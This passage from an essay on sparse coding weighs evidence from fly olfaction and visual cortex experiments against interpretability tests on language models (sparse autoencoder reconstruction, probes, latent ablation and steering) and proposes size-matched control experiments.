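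The sample should include weak activations as well as strong ones. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a unit that responded very selectively to Stonehenge, yet produced only 45 percent of its spikes in response to that picture. The rest came during 11 other pictures or between trials. If a model neuron has 100 activations of strength 10 and 2,000 of strength 1, the weak activations add up to twice as much as the strong ones. They may have less effect on the model than this total suggests, but researchers have to measure that effect before leaving them out. The most informative report would give the share of activations that fit the description at each level of strength.

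Finally, the tests should use hard negatives, inputs that resemble the described subject but should not activate the unit. In a good example from Quian Quiroga and colleagues, the Halle Berry unit responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, one of her film roles, but not to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. For the Colorado neuron, suitable hard negatives would be passages about skiing in Utah or mountains in Wyoming. Suppose the description still predicted the neuron's activity, and also fitted all of 300 activations drawn at random from a specified collection of text. Unrelated inputs could then account for at most about 1 percent of the neuron's activations in that kind of text.

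## Does the rest of the system use the sparse code?

Even if every unit has one clear meaning, later stages of the system may not use that meaning. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activity is (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat. An observer with access to both units can tell the animals apart. But if the next stage receives only the sum of the two activations, it gets 1 in both cases and can't distinguish them. Tang and colleagues' decoder, like this observer, could often identify an image from V1 activity, but later visual areas may use that activity differently.

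Silencing the dog unit would still change what the next stage receives, from 1 to 0. So if silencing has an effect, that shows only that the unit's activity reaches the next stage. To show that the system uses the code to tell dogs from cats, researchers need to disrupt the difference between the two patterns and find that the system then confuses the animals. The clearest experiment of this kind was done on the fly's sense of smell, not on cortex.

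### Blocking inhibition in the fly

A fly uses a part of its brain called the mushroom body to learn which odours to avoid. Many of the cells that carry odour signals to the mushroom body respond to most odours. The mushroom body's own cells, called Kenyon cells, respond much more sparsely, with only about 5 to 10 percent active for any one odour. Researchers think that when an odour comes with a punishment, the fly stores the memory by changing the output connections of the Kenyon cells that are active at the time.

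Sparse activity should make these memories easier to keep apart. If each odour activated a random 5 percent of 2,000 cells, about 5 of the 100 cells that stored a memory of one odour would also respond to another. If each odour activated 40 percent, about 320 of the 800 cells would respond to both.

In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested this idea by blocking the APL neuron. Each side of the brain has one. Kenyon cells excite it, and it inhibits them in return. The researchers used a protein that stops the neuron from signalling above 30 °C. By chance, the protein appeared in both APL neurons of some flies and in neither of others, so the flies without it, which were bred in the same way, could serve as controls.

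Before testing behaviour, Lin and colleagues imaged the Kenyon cells' responses to three odours. Two were mixtures of the same two chemicals, at ratios of 1:4 and 4:1. The third was δ-decalactone, which activates the fly's odour receptors only weakly. Blocking the APL neuron made the responses to the two mixtures less sparse and more alike. It did not change how sparse the response to δ-decalactone was, or how closely that response correlated with the response to the 4:1 mixture. The researchers therefore predicted that flies with blocked APL neurons would confuse the two mixtures but still tell the 4:1 mixture from δ-decalactone.

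Each fly smelled the 4:1 mixture while receiving electric shocks, and five minutes later chose between that mixture and either the other mixture or δ-decalactone. The researchers tested 694 flies, then dissected each one to see which APL neurons contained the protein. At 32 °C, flies with both neurons blocked were worse than controls at telling the two mixtures apart, but did as well as controls when the alternative was δ-decalactone. At 21 °C, when the protein has no effect, they were not impaired on either task.

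The normal result with δ-decalactone makes it unlikely that the flies had lost the ability to smell or learn. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that blocking the APL neuron might have had some other effect. To rule this out, they would have needed to activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells directly, with different degrees of sparseness and similarity, which was not possible at the time.

The experiment is better evidence for the value of low overlap between odour responses than for the value of low activity. Blocking the APL neuron made the response to the 4:1 mixture less sparse, but flies could still tell that mixture from δ-decalactone. Lin and colleagues concluded that sparse coding matters only to the extent that it makes the responses to different odours less alike. All Kenyon cells also appear to drive the inhibition and receive it, so the result doesn't show the selective competition between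 overlapping units that Olshausen and Field's model requires.

A weaker disruption can give misleading results. In earlier studies, researchers had reduced the APL neuron's production of GABA, the chemical it uses to inhibit other cells, and found that this could improve learning. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of this treatment on Kenyon cells and found that some responses grew slightly but sparseness did not change. The improvement in learning was therefore weak evidence about sparse coding. Researchers need to check that a disruption has changed the code before they interpret its effect on behaviour.

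### Doubts about the benefits

Extreme sparseness would have drawbacks, even in the fly. If each odour activated a single Kenyon cell, the mushroom body could represent only about 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever the cell for that odour failed to respond. The fly also needs to recognise an odour when the mixture of chemicals varies slightly, and overlap between responses helps with this. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* suggests that a sparse but not extremely sparse code may balance these needs.

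Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, argued more broadly against the supposed benefits of sparse coding. They claimed that it has several drawbacks, the most serious being a reduced ability to generalise. If two similar objects activate entirely separate cells, for example, learning about one can't directly change the response to the other.

They also argued that inhibitory cells and silent synapses (connections that currently transmit nothing) can help a brain learn quickly and store many memories without sparse activity. Suppose two inputs each activate ten cells and share eight of them. A later cell can still tell the inputs apart if its connections from the eight shared cells are silent. Here the activity is dense, but the later cell receives only a small part of it.

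This weakens the argument that the brain must use sparse activity because it is useful, since the brain can get the same benefit in other ways. It does not show that sparse activity is absent or useless. In Lund University's announcement of the study, Jörntell went further, saying that earlier findings of a sparse coding mechanism in the brain "are wrong". If he meant all brains, his claim conflicts with the fly experiment, in which inhibition kept activity sparse and blocking that inhibition caused a specific failure. The claim is harder to dismiss for cortex, where the evidence for such a mechanism is much weaker.

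### Simulated readout of visual cortex

The experiments that stimulated single cells in mouse V1 measured the effect on a decoder but didn't test the mouse's behavior, so they show that stimulation changed the information available in V1 without showing whether it changed the mouse's perception.

In *Perceptual Decision Making “Through the Eyes” of a Large-Scale Neural Model of V1* (2013), Shi, Wielaard and colleagues compared sparse and non-sparse ways of decoding activity in a simulated V1 of 4,096 spiking cells. They showed the model noisy pictures of faces and cars and trained decoders to distinguish faces from cars using the cells' spikes. Ten people did the same task.

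Each decoder computed a weighted sum of spike counts. The sparse decoder had a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which favours a few non-zero weights, as it does for the coefficients in sparse coding. The non-sparse decoder had a penalty on the squares of its weights, which spreads the weight over many cells.

Both decoders fitted human performance, and the statistical test could not reject either. The sparse decoder was more accurate and used between a hundredth and a tenth as many spike counts as the other. It is therefore more efficient, but the human results give no reason to think the brain uses it. A sparse decoder can ignore informative cells merely because of its penalty on non-zero weights. A decoder with few non-zero weights can also read dense activity, so a sparse readout is not evidence of a sparse code.

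Shi and colleagues also tested the code more directly by building five versions of the V1 model that differed in how sparse their activity was across cells. The decoder's accuracy (AUROC) rose from 0.73 in the least sparse version, with a kurtosis of 8.5, to 0.87 in the sparsest, with a kurtosis of 14.9. The correlation between sparseness and accuracy was 0.96. But five versions are few, and they may have differed in other ways that affected accuracy. Shi and colleagues also acknowledged that the brain probably does not identify complex objects from V1 alone.

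### Replacing activations with a reconstruction

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in a language model than in cortex. In one common test, they replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, run the later layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The predictions get worse if the reconstruction has lost something the later layers need.

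The results can look much better than they are because many studies report "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 with zeros and is 2.3 with the reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 97 percent of the loss. But if the model's developers needed ten times as much computing power to lower the loss from 2.3 to 2.0, using the reconstruction loses all the benefit of that extra computing power.

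Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of latents would mean inserting SAEs at several layers, which could do more damage. The estimate relies on a general formula for how loss falls with computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the right formula for a given model is usually hard to find.

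A poor result shows that the later layers use something the SAE missed, but a good result is harder to interpret because the later layers receive only the reconstructed vector, not the list of latents that produced it. For example, the two exact descriptions of the input (1, 1) given earlier produce the same reconstruction, so the model would behave identically with either one. Even a perfect reconstruction therefore can't show that the model uses the SAE's latents as units. In Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well but missed most of the true features.

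### Comparing latents with linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a concept. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few latents should need fewer examples than one trained on the raw activations, and it should work better on unfamiliar text.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents that differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them. They compared it with five standard methods that used the raw activations.

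The researchers chose a method for each task on one set of examples and measured its performance on another, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best one would have favoured the SAEs unfairly. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly as a result. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve average performance when examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other or when some labels were wrong.

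SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on the eight tasks whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. This was partly because the SAE probes relied on accidental patterns in the training data. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for mentions of living rooms raised the AUROC by 0.024.

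Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Model neurons did somewhat better, considering that they need no training. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally outperformed searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

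These comparisons are good evidence about which tool to use for detection, but weaker evidence about the language model, because a probe can detect information without showing whether the model uses it. A linear probe might do better because it picks up information the model doesn't use, and a latent might do worse even though later layers depend on it. Kantamneni and colleagues' results do weaken the argument that SAE latents must match the model's own concepts because they are so useful for finding them.

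### Removing a latent and predicting the effect

Researchers can test whether later layers depend on a latent by removing its contribution and seeing what changes. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest activations from many model neurons at once, and average loss rose only slightly, which shows that ordinary prediction hardly depends on them. But this result doesn't show which distinctions the remaining activations support.

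Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to predict the effect of removing a latent. They multiplied the latent's dictionary element by the table that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, which shows which tokens the latent promotes directly. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was almost zero in the early layers and more than half in the last.

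Liu and Deng then removed 100 of these latents per layer, one at a time, on text that strongly activated them. As a control, they removed other latents that were active at the same position and made an equally large contribution to the residual stream, but did not promote a coherent group of tokens. Removing the coherent latent changed the predicted token's score more than removing its control in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

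This design is strong because the prediction came first and the control was the same size. But the prediction is easy to satisfy. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector that points towards the output direction for "cold" will raise the score for "cold" unless later layers interfere. A vector made by hand from that output direction should do the same. The result confirms what the latent contributes, but it doesn't show that later layers treat the latent as a unit.

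Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic followed the effect through the later layers in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*. They studied latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models what MLP layers compute. Two of the latents looked almost the same, since both responded to text about the colour green and promoted tokens for "green". When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

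The latents differed in which later latents they connected to. The one with no effect connected mostly to latents for hex codes, which specify colours on web pages, so the researchers expected it to matter for a question about those codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A latent that has no effect on one prompt may therefore still matter on another.

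To see whether connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They gave the language model Opus 4.7 different information about the latents and asked it to rank the latents in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the one that changed the answer first, and guessing averages 0.5.

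| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Rankings based only on the activating text, the usual basis for describing a latent, were barely better than guessing. Adding information about connections improved the rankings, but most of the problem remained. There were few groups, and the researchers had chosen latents that looked alike, so descriptions probably predict effects better for ordinary latents. Still, a high description score is clearly not enough to show what a latent does.

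### Why successful steering is weak evidence

Steering means amplifying a unit to change a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap report that steering with model neurons works about as well as trained methods. For SAEs, the results depend on which latent is chosen. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that simple baselines steered models better than SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that capture patterns in the input from latents that directly influence the output, and argues that steering works well when the right latents are chosen. Some of the poor results may therefore come from choosing latents by what activates them.

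But even when steering works very well, it doesn't show that the model uses the direction as a unit. Suppose a model represents anger along one direction, and a researcher steers with another that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. Steering at a strength of 10 moves the model's activations by 3 along the anger direction. If angry text normally moves them by 2, the model will write angrily, although it never uses the researcher's direction by itself. A direction halfway between "formal" and "French" could also make text more formal, and a researcher who measured only formality would miss the French component.

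Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it was applied. If successful steering were enough to establish a direction's meaning, this direction would have four meanings. The trained vector may be unlike the directions the model normally uses, but Hewitt sees no reason to call an SAE's directions more natural. Steering therefore can't rule out that latents behave like this, though the experiment doesn't show that they often do.

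Model neurons have an advantage here because the model adds a neuron's vector to the residual stream whenever the neuron is active, so the direction is certainly one the model produces. But amplifying that vector far beyond its usual range can still cause effects that it never has in ordinary text. Removing a unit's normal contribution avoids this problem and is usually the better test.

### A specific deficit and a control of equal size

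To show that a system uses a sparse code, researchers need evidence like that which Lin and colleagues found in the fly. They should predict which distinctions the system will no longer make when they disrupt the code, and which it will still make. They should also confirm that the disruption changed the code as intended, and compare its effect with that of an equally large disruption elsewhere. The fly experiment lacked this last control. A good control would increase Kenyon cell activity by the same amount without making the responses to the two mixtures more alike.

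In a language model, researchers could replace the activations of two related latents with their average. With the dog and cat units, this would change both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). A next stage that only adds the activations would still get a total of 1 and behave as before, but one that reads the units separately could no longer distinguish dogs from cats. The change has a length of 0.71, so the control would be a change of the same length in an unrelated direction, at the same layer and on the same tokens.

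Suppose the model confuses dogs with cats in 2 percent of answers before the change and 40 percent after it, but still never confuses dogs with cars. If the control raises dog-cat confusion only to 4 percent, the model depends on the difference between those two latents. Researchers should also remove the difference between the model's average activations for dogs and for cats, scaled to the same length. If that causes as many of the same errors, the model uses the distinction, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the SAE's description of it.
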